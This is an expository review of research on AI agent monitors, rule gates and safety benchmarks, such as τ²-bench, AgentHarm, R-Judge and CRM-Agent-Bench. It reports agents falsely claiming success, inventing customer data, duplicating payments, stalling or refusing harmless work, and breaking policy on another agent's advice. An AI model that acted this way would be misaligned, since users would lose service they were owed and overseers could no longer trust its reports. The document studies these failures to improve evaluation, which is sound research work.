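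Zhu used the test to study how advice from one agent affects another. In the main experiment, three instances of the same model, two specialists and a coordinator, passed a recommendation to a fourth instance, which chose the script. Zhu delivered the recommendation, hid it, or replaced it with a neutral message of the same format. The experiment covered 48 task pairs and four models, with five repetitions of each combination. With the real recommendation, the agents broke the policy in 21.4% of cases. Hiding it cut violations to 1.0%, but success in the benign world fell from 96.5% to 55.9%. Zhu acknowledges that the low violation rate partly reflects tasks the agents no longer completed.

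A follow-up with 959 recommendations shows where the violations went.

| Agent's choice | Original recommendation | Neutral message |
|---|---|---|
| Check, then execute | 702 | 606 |
| Execute directly | 218 | 60 |
| No action | 39 | 293 |

The neutral message led to 158 fewer violations, but also to 96 fewer cases in which the agent did the task properly. Cases of no action rose by 254, the sum of the two. The violation rate fell from 22.7% to 6.3% over all cases, and from 23.7% to 9.0% among cases in which the agent acted. So the agents did choose more carefully without the advice, but the improvement was smaller than the drop in the overall rate.

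Claude Sonnet 5 is the clearest example of a difference in task completion that a rule monitor would miss. In the follow-up, it completed 41.3 percentage points fewer tasks with the neutral message than with the original recommendation, yet the paper's counts imply that it broke no rule with either.

An agent can have a low violation rate and still be useful. Zhu also tried a single agent that worked through each task in four passes. It had violations in 0.7% of cases and succeeded in 93.2% of the benign ones. The executor whose recommendation Zhu had hidden had nearly the same violation rate, 1.0%, but succeeded only 56.0% of the time in this comparison. The single agent had different information and worked differently, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference made it more useful.

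Zhu tested two instructions meant to make the agents more careful. Telling them to treat recommendations as evidence without authority cut violations by 9.4 points and benign success by 17.7 points. Telling them to check prerequisites before acting cut both by 8.9 points. The tasks are artificial, and in each one the agent picks one of three scripts, so the rates are not estimates for real agents. No human reviewers checked whether the scenarios were realistic.

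### Six accepted handoffs and no ending

An agent with more than one turn can also fail by repeating itself. In *R2A-Sales*, Qin and Zhao (2026) tested sales agents in Chinese-language conversations with simulated customers of three fictional businesses. The agents had up to six turns, and a ledger outside their control recorded which tool calls went through. In the cases behind the published results, the policy forbids or restricts the sales action, so the agent should usually decline, stop, or hand the customer over to a person.

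In one run, GPT-4.1 nano was serving a customer of a vocational training business. It successfully called the tool that hands a case to a person, then called it again on each remaining turn without ending the conversation. The ledger recorded six successful handoffs and no serious violation. Qin and Zhao call this outcome a "safe stall" and give it no credit. In a real business, somebody might have picked up the case after the first call, so the score may understate how well the customer was served. The other five calls did nothing for her, but nothing in them would cause a monitor that checks calls one at a time to reject them.

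Safe stalls made up 560 of the 10,944 interactive runs, or 5.12%. The share is small mainly because 8,815 runs ended in an unsafe failure. Of the other 2,129, 62% counted as safe successes and 26% as safe stalls. The remaining 12% broke down in some other way, for example because the software couldn't read the format of the model's output. These proportions depend on another language model's judgement of what the agents wrote, and Qin and Zhao have not published a comparison with human judgements.

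In some of the safe successes, the agent also did nothing useful. Qwen3-8B had the highest rate of safe success among the eight models, at 21.4%, but in all of these runs its decisive last message copied something the customer had written earlier. In a run with an extra prompt to keep track of the conversation, the model repeated the customer's refusal to her, and the scoring program counted this as a safe ending. When Qin and Zhao gave no credit for copied messages unless a verified tool call had brought about the ending, Qwen3-8B's rate dropped to 3.0%.

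Qin and Zhao wrote six control scenarios in which the policy permits the action, to catch agents that refuse everything or hand over too early. But these scenarios belong to the development set, and none of the published results use them. They accept that their main score therefore cannot distinguish an agent that holds back when it should from one that refuses everything.

### When inability counts as safety

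An agent may also do nothing harmful because it can't. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines four benchmarks of agent safety, using up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. One of them, AgentHarm, gives agents harmful tasks that take several steps and grades how much of each task they complete. An agent's safety score is $1 - \bar s$, where $\bar s$ is the average share of the grading criteria it met. The benchmark records refusals separately from this score, so an agent that tries to do harm and fails gets the same credit as one that refuses.

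Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models compared, at 0.89. But this small model gave usable output on only 116 of 300 items in InjecAgent, a test of whether agents follow instructions that an attacker has planted in tool results. Some of its safety on AgentHarm was therefore probably inability, although the score alone isn't enough to tell how much. Weak models don't always score well on safety. Mistral Nemo did slightly worse than Llama 3.1 8B on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and scored only 0.35 on AgentHarm.

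A model could also score high by refusing too much. Claude 3 Haiku came second on AgentHarm, with 0.81, and in a separate test it refused 60% of harmless prompts that only looked dangerous. Across 17 models, however, Wang and colleagues found no association between AgentHarm scores and refusals of harmless prompts. This is evidence against blanket refusal as a general explanation for high scores, but a model's tendency to refuse questions may differ from its tendency to refuse tasks that involve tools.

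R-Judge, which asks models to label recorded agent traces as safe or unsafe, rewards an equally unhelpful policy. Its main score is $F_1$, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct) and recall (the share of unsafe traces that the model catches). A judge that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of unsafe traces, $\pi$. Its score is

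$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi},$$

which comes to 0.690 for R-Judge, where 52.7% of the traces are unsafe. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, even though all five could tell safe from unsafe traces to some extent. As a monitor, the judge that always answers "unsafe" would block every action. Balanced accuracy, which averages the results on safe and unsafe traces, gives it 0.5, the same as guessing.

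If inability explained much of the variation in a safety score, models rated safer might complete fewer ordinary tasks. Wang and colleagues compared scores from AgentHarm, InjecAgent and R-Judge with success on 40 retail tasks from τ²-bench. Knowledge could influence both, so they removed the part of each ranking that could be predicted from results on GPQA and MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and then correlated what was left.

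Knowledge had a rank correlation of 0.60 with task success. After the adjustment, no safety score had a detectable correlation with task success. The correlations were −0.23 for AgentHarm, 0.16 for InjecAgent, and −0.09 or 0.19 for R-Judge, depending on the measure. These estimates are very uncertain because they come from only 19 or 20 models. The 95% interval for AgentHarm runs from −0.79 to 0.23, so safer models could have a strong tendency to finish fewer tasks or a weak tendency to finish more. The study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or stronger, and each model attempted the retail tasks only once.

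## What happens to the task after a monitor blocks an action

Some agents achieve nothing because a monitor stops them and they find no other way to do the task. Suppose the shop's agent tries to cancel order A17 before the customer has agreed. The monitor blocks the call, which prevents one forbidden action but doesn't get the customer the $120 she wants.

### The block-and-revise loop

Many monitors give the agent another chance after a block. The process works like this:

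1. The agent proposes a tool call.
2. The monitor checks the call against the rules.
3. If the call passes, the software runs it. If it fails, the agent receives an error message instead of a result, usually with a reason such as "the customer has not confirmed the cancellation".
4. The agent proposes something else, and the monitor checks that too.
5. If the agent reaches a limit on rejections, the loop ends.

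Systems differ in what they do when the agent runs out of attempts. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that allows three attempts per turn and then runs the last proposed action, even if the monitor has rejected it. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes a stricter design, in which the monitor permanently blocks the call after the last retry and alerts a person, who receives the full history.

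The right response to a block depends on whether the rules allow another way to do the task. In one of Sah and colleagues' airline runs, the rules allowed the agent to change a reservation after checking the customer's identity, but it tried to make the change without checking. The monitor rejected the call and named the missing check. The agent apologised, asked for either a passport number or an email address and ZIP code, and then completed the change.

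An agent can also overlook a permitted way to complete its task. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a run in which a customer agreed to a booking, but the booking call failed because of a formatting error. The agent tried again without asking the customer, and the monitor blocked the second call because its rules allow only one attempt per confirmation. The agent needed only to ask the customer to confirm again, but it told the customer that a "system restriction" prevented the booking and transferred the case to a human.

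Sometimes the rules permit no way to do what the user asks, and the agent should refuse or hand the case off. In another of Sah and colleagues' runs, a customer wanted a full refund for a basic-economy ticket and claimed to have booked it ten hours earlier. According to the database, the booking was more than 24 hours old and had no insurance, so the policy didn't allow a refund. The agent tried to issue one anyway, and the monitor blocked the call. The agent then explained the policy, kept refusing when the customer insisted, and transferred the case to a human.

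That run counted as a success, but an agent that gave up immediately could have passed too. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks. An agent that gives up after a block will therefore often pass an airline task, but rarely a retail one.

### The Verifier Tax

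Sah and colleagues ran 2,970 τ-bench conversations to measure how blocking actions affects the task. Two open models, GLM-4-9B and GPT-OSS-20B, each attempted 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks three times in each of three set-ups. In the baseline, the model's tool calls ran immediately. In Triad, the same model also acted as a planner, which chose the next step, and as a verifier, which checked each proposed action for general mistakes. Triad-Safety added explicit policy rules to the verifier's prompt.

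The paper reports that the verifier intercepted up to 94% of the proposals that broke the policy. Yet at most 5.3% of runs in any set-up both succeeded and complied with the policy, and with the larger model this share was always below 1%. The two set-ups with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as the baseline, an overhead that Sah and colleagues call the verifier tax. They conclude that the verifiers identify violations well, but that agents often cannot find a compliant alternative after a rejection.

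The overall success rates make this conclusion doubtful. The table compares success in all runs with success in runs that had an intervention, which the paper defines as a rejected proposal or a tool error.

| Model and tasks | Baseline, all runs | Triad, all runs | Triad, after an intervention | Triad-Safety, all runs | Triad-Safety, after an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 25.3% | 23.0% | 23.3% | 20.9% |
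| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 20.0% | 16.6% | 21.5% | 17.4% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 26.0% | 26.2% | 25.3% | 23.9% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 6.0% | 5.5% | 6.1% |

The larger model succeeded in 17 to 23% of runs with an intervention and in 20 to 25% of all runs. For the smaller model, the two rates differ by at most 1.4 percentage points. So the recovery rates are low mostly because the agents fail most tasks anyway. In the airline tasks, both models scored below the 38% that an agent gets for doing nothing.

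Comparing runs with and without problems gives a slightly larger gap. Across both models, 21.3% of runs without rejections or tool errors succeeded, compared with 18.7% of runs that had only rejections. Blocking may not cause even this gap, since agents probably propose more forbidden actions in harder tasks. Tool errors seem to be a worse sign, with success rates of 13.1% in runs that had only tool errors and 7.7% in runs that had both rejections and tool errors.

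The agents also rarely got stuck in the rejection loop. Sah and colleagues counted 2,414 unbroken series of rejections, and over 95% of them contained only one rejection, so the agent could usually find something the verifier would accept. But the verifier can accept an apology or a question that brings the task no closer to completion.

After three rejections, the system ran the last proposal anyway, so it could let a forbidden action through. This happened in 28 runs, under 1.5% of those with a verifier. The verifier gave the same reason all three times in these runs, so more retries would probably not have helped. Only one of the 28 succeeded, so ending them all as failures would have changed the success rate in just one set-up, by a single run.

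A more specific cause of the low share of compliant successes is that the larger model made up data, such as a customer or order number, in 93.7% of its retail runs. In one baseline run, the customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent searched for a "John Doe" with the ZIP code 12345. The tool accepted the search, and the run counted as a success. The verifier in Triad-Safety might not have stopped this call, because it was prompted to approve any tool that searches for a customer's identity. If the verifier approves a violation, the agent has no rejection to recover from, so this part of the result is not evidence that agents recover badly.

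Part of the overhead comes from the planner, which runs even when the verifier rejects nothing. The researchers did not test a verifier without a planner, so the overhead of verification alone is unknown.

### When blocking raises success

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found that blocking forbidden actions helped an agent based on gpt-4o-mini complete more of the airline tasks in τ²-bench. They added four fixed checks, which they call gates, to the agent. One gate rejects any cancellation that the airline's policy forbids. The agent's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repetition with three times as many runs produced almost the same gain.

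Blocking helps because the airline's tools don't enforce the policy. If an agent tries to cancel a non-refundable reservation and nothing blocks the call, the tool cancels it without an error and the final database is wrong. Most of the improvement came from the 26 tasks in which a gate rejected a call, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. But two thirds of the runs on these tasks still failed. In one task, the agent kept running into the same rejection and failed all five runs.

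NOMOS uses a language model to turn a written policy into rules, which an ordinary program then enforces. Yu and colleagues tested it with the model gemma-4-26B on τ²-bench and on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants an attacker's instructions in the data an agent reads. The AgentDojo figures here are for tasks without an attack.

| Tasks | Success without the gate | Success with the gate |
|---|---|---|
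| τ²-bench airline | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| τ²-bench retail | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| AgentDojo travel | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| AgentDojo banking | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| AgentDojo workspace | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| AgentDojo Slack | 90.5% | 14.3% |

Without the gate, two thirds of the agent's changes on the airline tasks broke the policy. With the gate, the agent made 116 changes instead of 353. The gain in single-run success could be due to chance, because its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.2 to +18.0 points. The gains in the probability of succeeding two, three or four times in a row are statistically significant.

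The agent also became more consistent. Its probability of succeeding in all five runs rose from 20.0% to 32.0%, and the ratio of that probability to its single-run success rate rose from 0.51 to 0.67. A ratio of 1 would mean that the agent either always or never succeeds at a given task.

However, higher success doesn't mean that the agents found permitted routes after being blocked. In Yu and colleagues' tests with Llama-3.3-70B, adding the gate raised success on the airline tasks from 22.8% to 46.8%, yet the gate let through only 28 changes in 250 runs. The 46.8% equals 117 successful runs, so at least 89 of them changed nothing in the database. The gate mainly stopped the agent from making changes in tasks where it shouldn't have made any. This protects the airline and the customer from errors such as a wrongly cancelled flight, but it doesn't show that the agent can complete a booking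 after a rejection.

In some tasks, a gate can make almost all the decisions. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) describes a test in which a user asks an agent to carry out steps of a project. The agent should do each step unless it is already done, cancelled or waiting for an earlier step. Behind the paper's gate, a simple program that attempted every request scored at least 0.99 out of 1, because the only decision was whether to carry out the requested step, and the gate made it. To issue a refund, an agent must also choose the right order and amount, which such a gate can't supply.

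### When blocking changes little

On the retail tasks, NOMOS had no significant effect on success. The agent made 611 changes without the gate and 582 with it, even though the gate blocked 208 calls. Most of the blocks were for missing confirmations, so the agent probably often asked the customer and then made the change. Asking made the agent more compliant, but if the customer wanted the change anyway, the final database would have been the same without the confirmation. The share of runs that were both successful and compliant rose from 41.0% to 47.8%, although most of this gain disappears if one yes counts as confirmation for several changes.

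This may also explain why the verifiers in *The Verifier Tax* did so little to improve task success. The paper's example rules concern identity checks and confirmations, and an agent can skip these and still produce the right final state, as in trace F.

A gate is also redundant if the tools already enforce the policy. Retail tools on τ²-bench reject many forbidden calls, such as cancelling an order that is no longer pending. When Reddy and colleagues added gates to eight retail tasks, the success rate fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. They attribute most of the drop to a programming error that made a gate reject corrected calls.

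A gate has little to block if an agent rarely breaks the rules. Zhang and colleagues tested the same gate on two agents in the airline tasks. The success rate rose from 39% to 54% for the agent with a 235-billion-parameter model, but didn't change for the agent with a 35-billion-parameter model, which seldom violated the policy.

### When blocking lowers success

Blocking does the most damage when the rules forbid something that the task requires. In AgentDojo's Slack tasks, the agent may have to summarise an article that a colleague posted and send the summary to the team. One NOMOS rule forbids the agent from opening a web page that the user hasn't named. This stops attackers from sending the agent to pages they choose, but it also blocks the colleague's link. With the gate, no attack succeeded, but success on ordinary Slack tasks fell by 76 points. The drop might be smaller in practice,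 because an agent could ask the user to approve the link. In AgentDojo, the agent receives a single instruction and has no user to answer its questions.

A monitor can also reject calls that the policy permits. Reddy and colleagues compared the rejected calls with the benchmark's reference solutions. All 161 of the cancellation gate's rejections were right, but 40 of the baggage gate's 42 were wrong, because the reference solution included the rejected call. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) reports a similar problem in an experiment with 2,160 airline and retail runs. The gates rejected valid requests because they worked from a summary that sometimes left out the order's status or the fact that the customer had been identified. They also did not significantly reduce forbidden changes.

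Frequent interventions may also distract an agent from an action it needs to take. *AgentTether* (2026) describes a system that warns agents during a run. In its banking tests, the 13 tasks that the warnings helped averaged 11.3 interventions, and the three they hurt averaged 29.3. Three tasks are too few to establish a pattern, and an agent that is already struggling would probably trigger more warnings anyway.

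A badly written rule can block every action an agent could take. The retail policy requires the agent to identify the customer first, and the language model in NOMOS translated this into a rule that blocked all tools until the agent had done so. These included the two search tools the agent needs to identify anyone, so the agent couldn't have made any tool calls under the original rule. NOMOS checks for such deadlocks and removed the two search tools from the rule before using it.

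## Wrong, partial and duplicated actions that break no rule

A monitor that lets a call through has checked only that the rules allow it. The agent may still be cancelling the wrong order or paying the wrong amount. Unlike an idle agent, it then leaves changes that somebody may have to undo.

### Five mistakes that the shop's rules allow

The customer in the running example wants order A17 cancelled and her $120 back. The table shows five ways an agent can act within the shop's four rules and still get this wrong. For the last row, suppose the refund tool accepts only open orders, so the agent has to issue the refund before it cancels the order.

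| Mistake | What the agent does | Why the monitor allows it | Postcondition that is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong object | Cancels and refunds A18, another of her orders | A18 is also hers | A17 is cancelled |
| Wrong value | Refunds $12 (trace C) | $12 is under the maximum | The refund is exactly $120 |
| Missing step | Cancels A17 and never calls the refund tool (trace D) | There is no refund call to check | A refund exists |
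| Step done twice | Refunds $120 two times | Each refund is within the maximum | Refunds for A17 add up to $120 |
| Wrong order | Cancels A17, after which the refund tool rejects it | No rule covers the order of these two calls | A refund exists |

The shop wrote its rules for all customers, but "A17" and "$120" come from one customer's request. A general rule can limit which orders the agent may act on and how much it may pay, but it can't specify the right order or amount.

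A rule that requires the customer to confirm the exact order and amount would catch many of these mistakes, if the customer pays attention. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), who built the original τ-bench, describe a customer who wants to exchange a lamp for a less bright one, preferably with an AC adapter. The agent, based on GPT-4o, recommended the wrong lamp, and the simulated customer agreed without checking its features. That agreement would have satisfied a confirmation rule. Requests can also leave out a value that the agent needs. According to the survey *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), models then tend to make up a plausible value when they should ask for it.

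The monitor checks tool calls, so it can't detect a step the agent never took. In another of Yao and colleagues' examples, a customer wanted a wrong address corrected in all her orders, and the agent stopped after checking one. A postcondition catches this only if it covers all her orders, including the ones the agent never opened.

The second $120 refund is a borderline case. Anyone reading "never refund more than the customer paid" would take it to forbid refunding $240 in total, but the predicate in the AgentSpec version compares each refund on its own with the $120 the customer paid. A better predicate would add earlier refunds to the new one before comparing.

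A rule can also prevent tool calls from being made in the wrong order, because monitors like Agent-C can require one call before another. But the developer has to foresee the mistake. Under τ-bench's retail policy, the agent may call the exchange tool only once per order, so it should first collect all the items that the customer wants to exchange. In one run, GPT-4o exchanged the first item immediately and could not exchange the second. A monitor that counted exchange calls would have allowed the first and blocked the second, so the customer would still have had only one of the two items exchanged.

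Sometimes the agent can't know that it is acting too early. *Trajectory2Gym* (2026) describes a retail conversation in which an agent submitted an exchange and the customer then asked for a return instead. The exchange had changed the order's status, so the return was no longer possible. In a different agent's conversation about the same task, the customer changed her mind before the agent had submitted anything, and the return went through.

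### How common each mistake is

Yao and colleagues read 40 failed retail runs by GPT-4o and set aside four in which the task was faulty. Of the other 36, 55% involved a wrong argument in a tool call or wrong information given to the customer, 25% a wrong decision about what to do, and 19% a request that the agent only partly resolved. The sample is small, and the model dates from 2024. In *STAGE-Claw*, a 2026 benchmark, 95.4% of failed runs had missing, incomplete or misdirected changes to tools such as calendars and email, though most of these runs had other faults too.

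The five mistakes overlap, so exact shares for each would mean little. A $0 refund, as in trace E, could count as a wrong value or a missing step. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a language model sorted 6,967 mistakes from coding, terminal and science runs using a list of 88 categories, including "wrong target", "wrong parameters", "skipped a step" and "actions out of order". A second model agreed with the first fairly well on the ten broad families of mistakes (κ = 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but poorly on the individual categories (κ = 0.30).

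When a procedure is fixed, an agent's errors can be classified exactly. *Beyond State Machines* (Garigipati, Ayan and colleagues, 2026) compares the agent's sequence of calls with the correct sequence. The agent stopped too soon if its calls match only the beginning of the procedure, and it made an ordering error if it made the same calls in a different order. The paper tests this on a telecom procedure that gives a phone its network address in three steps. The order was never wrong in the 600 runs where the model made the calls itself, but three steps leave little room for such an error. The method is too strict for customer service, since a harmless extra lookup would count as a failure.

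### When a careful agent repeats a step

Suppose the agent calls the refund tool and the connection times out. The refund may or may not have gone through. If the agent tries again, the customer may get $240, and if it doesn't, she may get nothing.

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested agents for this problem using six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment. Li injected faults into the agents' calls and recorded every effect in a ledger. For each required effect, the ledger shows how many times it happened during the run and how many instances remained at the end. An agent passes in full only if every required effect is present and none happened too often. A double charge that the agent later refunds still counts as a duplicate, although a check of the final balance could miss it.

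Each task told the agent to perform every action exactly once. When the action went through but the reply got lost, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they checked whether it had gone through before retrying. But when the first request was still on its way, they duplicated the action in 56% of runs. The check found nothing, the agent sent the request again, and both requests went through. A monitor that enforced "check before you retry" would have found no violation in such a run.

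Li proves that unless an agent knows the longest possible delay, checking alone can't ensure that it resends lost requests without duplicating slow ones. While a request is pending, the agent sees what it would see if the request had been lost. If it would eventually resend a lost request, it will also resend one that takes longer than it waits. After a fault, agents duplicated about 30% of the actions they could look up but 13% of those they couldn't, because they usually asked a simulated human operator about the latter.

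The remedy is an idempotency key, a label that the agent sends with a request so that the service carries out the request at most once. Offering keys for every action cut the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. Li caused the faults on purpose, so these rates are weak evidence of how often duplicates occur in ordinary use. The agent's own report seems to be a poor way to find duplicates, since agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs with a duplicate.

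### The contracts in CRM-Agent-Bench

The most direct evidence on how often compliant agents fail comes from Salesforce, which sells customer relationship management (CRM) software. In *CRM-Agent-Bench*, Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026) tested 16 systems on 555 tasks in nine areas of business, such as retail, travel and payments. Each task starts with a fresh database of invented records, and a language model plays the customer. Each task has a contract, which is a list of checks drawn from six families.

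| Check | Tasks that use it | Mistake it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| The required calls succeeded | 529 | Missing step |
| The calls had the right arguments | 493 | Wrong object or value |
| The calls came in the right order | 164 | Wrong order |
| The replies contain what the customer needs to know | 402 | Missing or wrong information |
| The final state is right | 180 | Step done twice, among others |
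| The agent did nothing forbidden | 165 | Broken prohibition |

A language model judges the replies, and ordinary programs do the other checks. If $D_i$ is the set of checks in the contract for task $i$, and each check $c$ returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the result is

$$Y_i = \prod_{c \in D_i} c.$$

The check scores are multiplied, so one failed check makes the result zero. An agent that replies politely and accurately still scores zero if a payment is missing, as does one that reaches the correct final state but makes a forbidden call along the way.

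### A $15.50 checkout that ran twice

In one payments task, the agent must handle a $15.50 PayPal checkout. It has to process the payment, send a receipt, award loyalty points and log the transaction, in that order. It must also tell the customer that she earned 155 points, and her loyalty balance must be 155 at the end.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 did all of this in its first turn. The simulated customer then pressed it for timestamps and identifiers that the tools had not returned. The agent responded by claiming that it had made up the earlier result, although the trace shows that the calls had succeeded. On a later turn it ran the whole checkout again, which created a second payment transaction and awarded another 155 points.

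All the required calls had succeeded, so the action check passed. The order check also passed, because it looks for the four calls in sequence and ignores extra ones. The judge found the statement about 155 points and passed the reply. It also wrongly reported no contradiction, even though the agent had denied a checkout that took place. Only the state check failed, because the loyalty balance was 310.

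The postcondition on the points balance caught the extra payment by luck. Banerjee and colleagues list no check on the amount charged for this task, so the run would have passed without the extra points. Prohibiting repeated payments would be awkward here because customers sometimes buy the same thing twice. Whether the second $15.50 is a mistake depends on how many purchases the customer asked for.

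For four of the systems, Banerjee and colleagues calculated that grading only the replies would have overstated success rates by 10.5 to 11.0 percentage points.

Across all 16 systems, the most common reason for failure is a required call that never succeeded. It accounts for 54 failed tasks for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best system overall, and 157 for Nemotron Super 3 120B, the worst case. Wrong arguments account for only 5 to 14 tasks per system. The counting method exaggerates the difference, because each failed run gets one label and missing calls take priority. A run with a missing call and a wrong amount therefore counts only as a missing call.

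### 644 compliant failures

In 165 of the tasks, the contract contains at least one prohibition. It may forbid using a tool, passing certain arguments, such as another customer's account number, or changing certain records. Running 16 systems on these tasks gives 2,640 trials.

| | Passed the full contract | Failed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept every prohibition | 1,764 | 644 | 2,408 |
| Broke a prohibition | 0 | 232 | 232 |
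| Total | 1,764 | 876 | 2,640 |

The agents kept every prohibition in 91.2% of trials but passed the full contract in only 66.8%. Of the 876 failures, 644 (73.5%) were compliant. A monitor that enforced all these prohibitions perfectly would have raised no alarm in nearly three quarters of the failed trials. Looking only at the compliant trials, the share that failed is

$$\frac{644}{2408} \approx 26.7\%.$$

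"Compliant" means something slightly different here than it does for the shop. The prohibitions cover protected records, which an ordinary rule monitor might not. They don't include requirements to do one thing before another, which Banerjee and colleagues check separately. An agent that skipped a required identity check could therefore be among the 644, even though it would have broken the shop's first rule. The paper doesn't report how many such cases there are.

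The contracts can also be wrong. Banerjee and colleagues wrote the checks, confirmed that a reference solution passes the programmatic checks that require something, and list review by outside experts as future work. All 16 systems faced the same 165 tasks, so a single faulty check could cause up to 16 false failures. The contracts probably also pass some runs that should fail. Only 200 of the 555 tasks have any check on the final state, including checks on protected records, and a duplicated checkout in one of the other tasks might well pass.

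The simulated customers are another source of error. In an earlier run outside the main results, a customer only wanted to know the status of an order. The agent, Grok 4.6, asked for a PIN, and the customer invented one, which the agent tried 18 times. The agent also looked up the order and found that it had been delivered, but never told her.

All 16 systems also ran in the same scaffold, the software around the model. Before each turn, the scaffold picks one group of tools for the agent or refuses the request. A different scaffold could change both the compliance and success rates.

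The compliance figures come from a single trial per task. Banerjee and colleagues repeated the whole benchmark twice more, and each system's overall success rate stayed fairly stable, with standard deviations of 0.5 to 2.1 percentage points. Results on individual tasks were less stable: Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 480 tasks in both of the later rounds, but its result on 30 others changed between them. So the totals are probably reliable for this scaffold, but a difference of two or three tasks between systems is not.

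### The probability of success given compliance

Someone who knows nothing about a trial except that it is one of the 2,640 should put its chance of success at 66.8%. Learning that the agent kept every prohibition raises the estimate. Let $K$ be the event that it kept them and $S$ the event that it passed the full contract. The contract includes the prohibitions, so every success is also compliant, and

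$$P(S \mid K) = \frac{P(S \cap K)}{P(K)} = \frac{P(S)}{P(K)} = \frac{1764}{2408} \approx 73.3\%.$$

The 6.5-point rise comes entirely from dropping 232 trials that had failed by definition. The numerator is 1,764 in both calculations, so the rise is not evidence that agents which respect prohibitions are also better at the rest of the job.

Compliant agents passed all the other checks in 73.3% of trials. The paper gives no matching figure for the 232 trials with a violation, so it doesn't show whether compliant agents do better work. Compliance went together with better work only if fewer than 170 of those 232 trials passed the other checks. It is quite possible that 170 or more did. In trace F, for example, the agent skips the identity check and then does everything else correctly.

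The 73.3% is also an average over very different systems. By the paper's counts, 18.3% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's compliant trials failed, compared with 40.7% of GPT-4.1 Nano's. Compliance is therefore a much better sign of success for Claude Sonnet 4.6 than for GPT-4.1 Nano, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 is more capable.

### The most compliant system

Nemotron Super 3 120B obeyed every prohibition in 157 of the 165 trials (95.2%), more than any other system, but it ranked only 14th in overall success, at 65.6%. It also made the fewest tool calls, averaging 2.09 per task.

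These three facts fit an agent that often avoids breaking rules by not acting. Its failures also fit this explanation, since it failed 191 of its 555 tasks and left out a required call in at least 157 of those failures. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B, by contrast, made the most calls, 7.68 per task, and tied for the lowest compliance rate, 84.8%.

But this evidence is circumstantial. The average of 2.09 covers all 555 tasks, and the paper gives no separate figure for the 165 with prohibitions. An agent that missed a call may have called the wrong tool rather than done nothing. Nemotron Super also led in compliance by only two trials. Muse Glimmer 30B kept every prohibition in 155 trials and passed the full contract in 115 of the 165, compared with 98 for Nemotron Super.

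The scaffold is another possible explanation. Every forbidden tool is available in its task's business area, but the agent can use it only on turns when the scaffold has picked the group of tools that contains it. Banerjee and colleagues point out that an agent that never uses a forbidden tool may have decided against it, done nothing, or never had access to it. To tell these cases apart, someone would have to check Nemotron Super's 157 compliant trials and count those in which it had access to the forbidden tool but continued the task without using it.

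## Checking the final state instead of the agent's report

In trace D, the agent cancels order A17 and tells the customer that her refund is on its way, but never calls the refund tool. A rule monitor finds nothing wrong with this run, and a manager who skimmed the conversation probably wouldn't either. To discover the failure, someone has to look for the refund in the shop's database.

### How often agents report success after failing

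Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, counted false successes in 9,876 runs from the public τ²-bench leaderboard. The runs came from eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The agents failed 1,730 runs, and Advani sorted these failures by the agent's last message.

| Tasks | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
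| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

In an honest failure, the agent admits that it can't do the task, passes the case to a human, or is still asking for permission when the run ends. Across the three domains, 616 runs were false successes, or 36% of the failures and 6% of all runs.

A program assigned these labels by searching for word patterns. A failed run counts as a false success if its last message contains a phrase indicating completion, such as "successfully" or "has been", and no phrase indicating failure, such as "I cannot". Human labels matched the program's on 91.5% of a sample of 200 runs that excluded ambiguous cases.

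The program doesn't check whether the claimed action took place. In trace C, the agent could truthfully write "Your refund of $12 has been processed", and the run would still count as a false success because the database is wrong. The 616 cases therefore probably include both agents that accurately reported a wrong action and agents that reported an action they never took.

False successes ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Advani found that in these runs the model tended to reason that the action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

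The telecom figure may be low because the customer can check her phone and tell the agent if it still has no signal. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, since it rests on one domain with only 15 false successes. The word patterns could also have lowered the figure, because they mostly describe refunds, bookings and cancellations. A closing message like "Your phone is connected now" matches none of them and counts as ambiguous. But even if every ambiguous telecom failure were a false success, the share would be 21%, less than half the figure for the other two domains.

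Advani also looked for false success in AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps such as email, payments and music. AppWorld agents write "success" or "fail" into a database field when they finish, so nobody has to interpret their wording. Agents wrote "success" in 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs with an entry in this field. Advani left out two agent designs that always write "success". This result is good evidence that the word patterns didn't create the false successes. Because the runs come from much older models, such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, it is poor evidence of how common false success is today.

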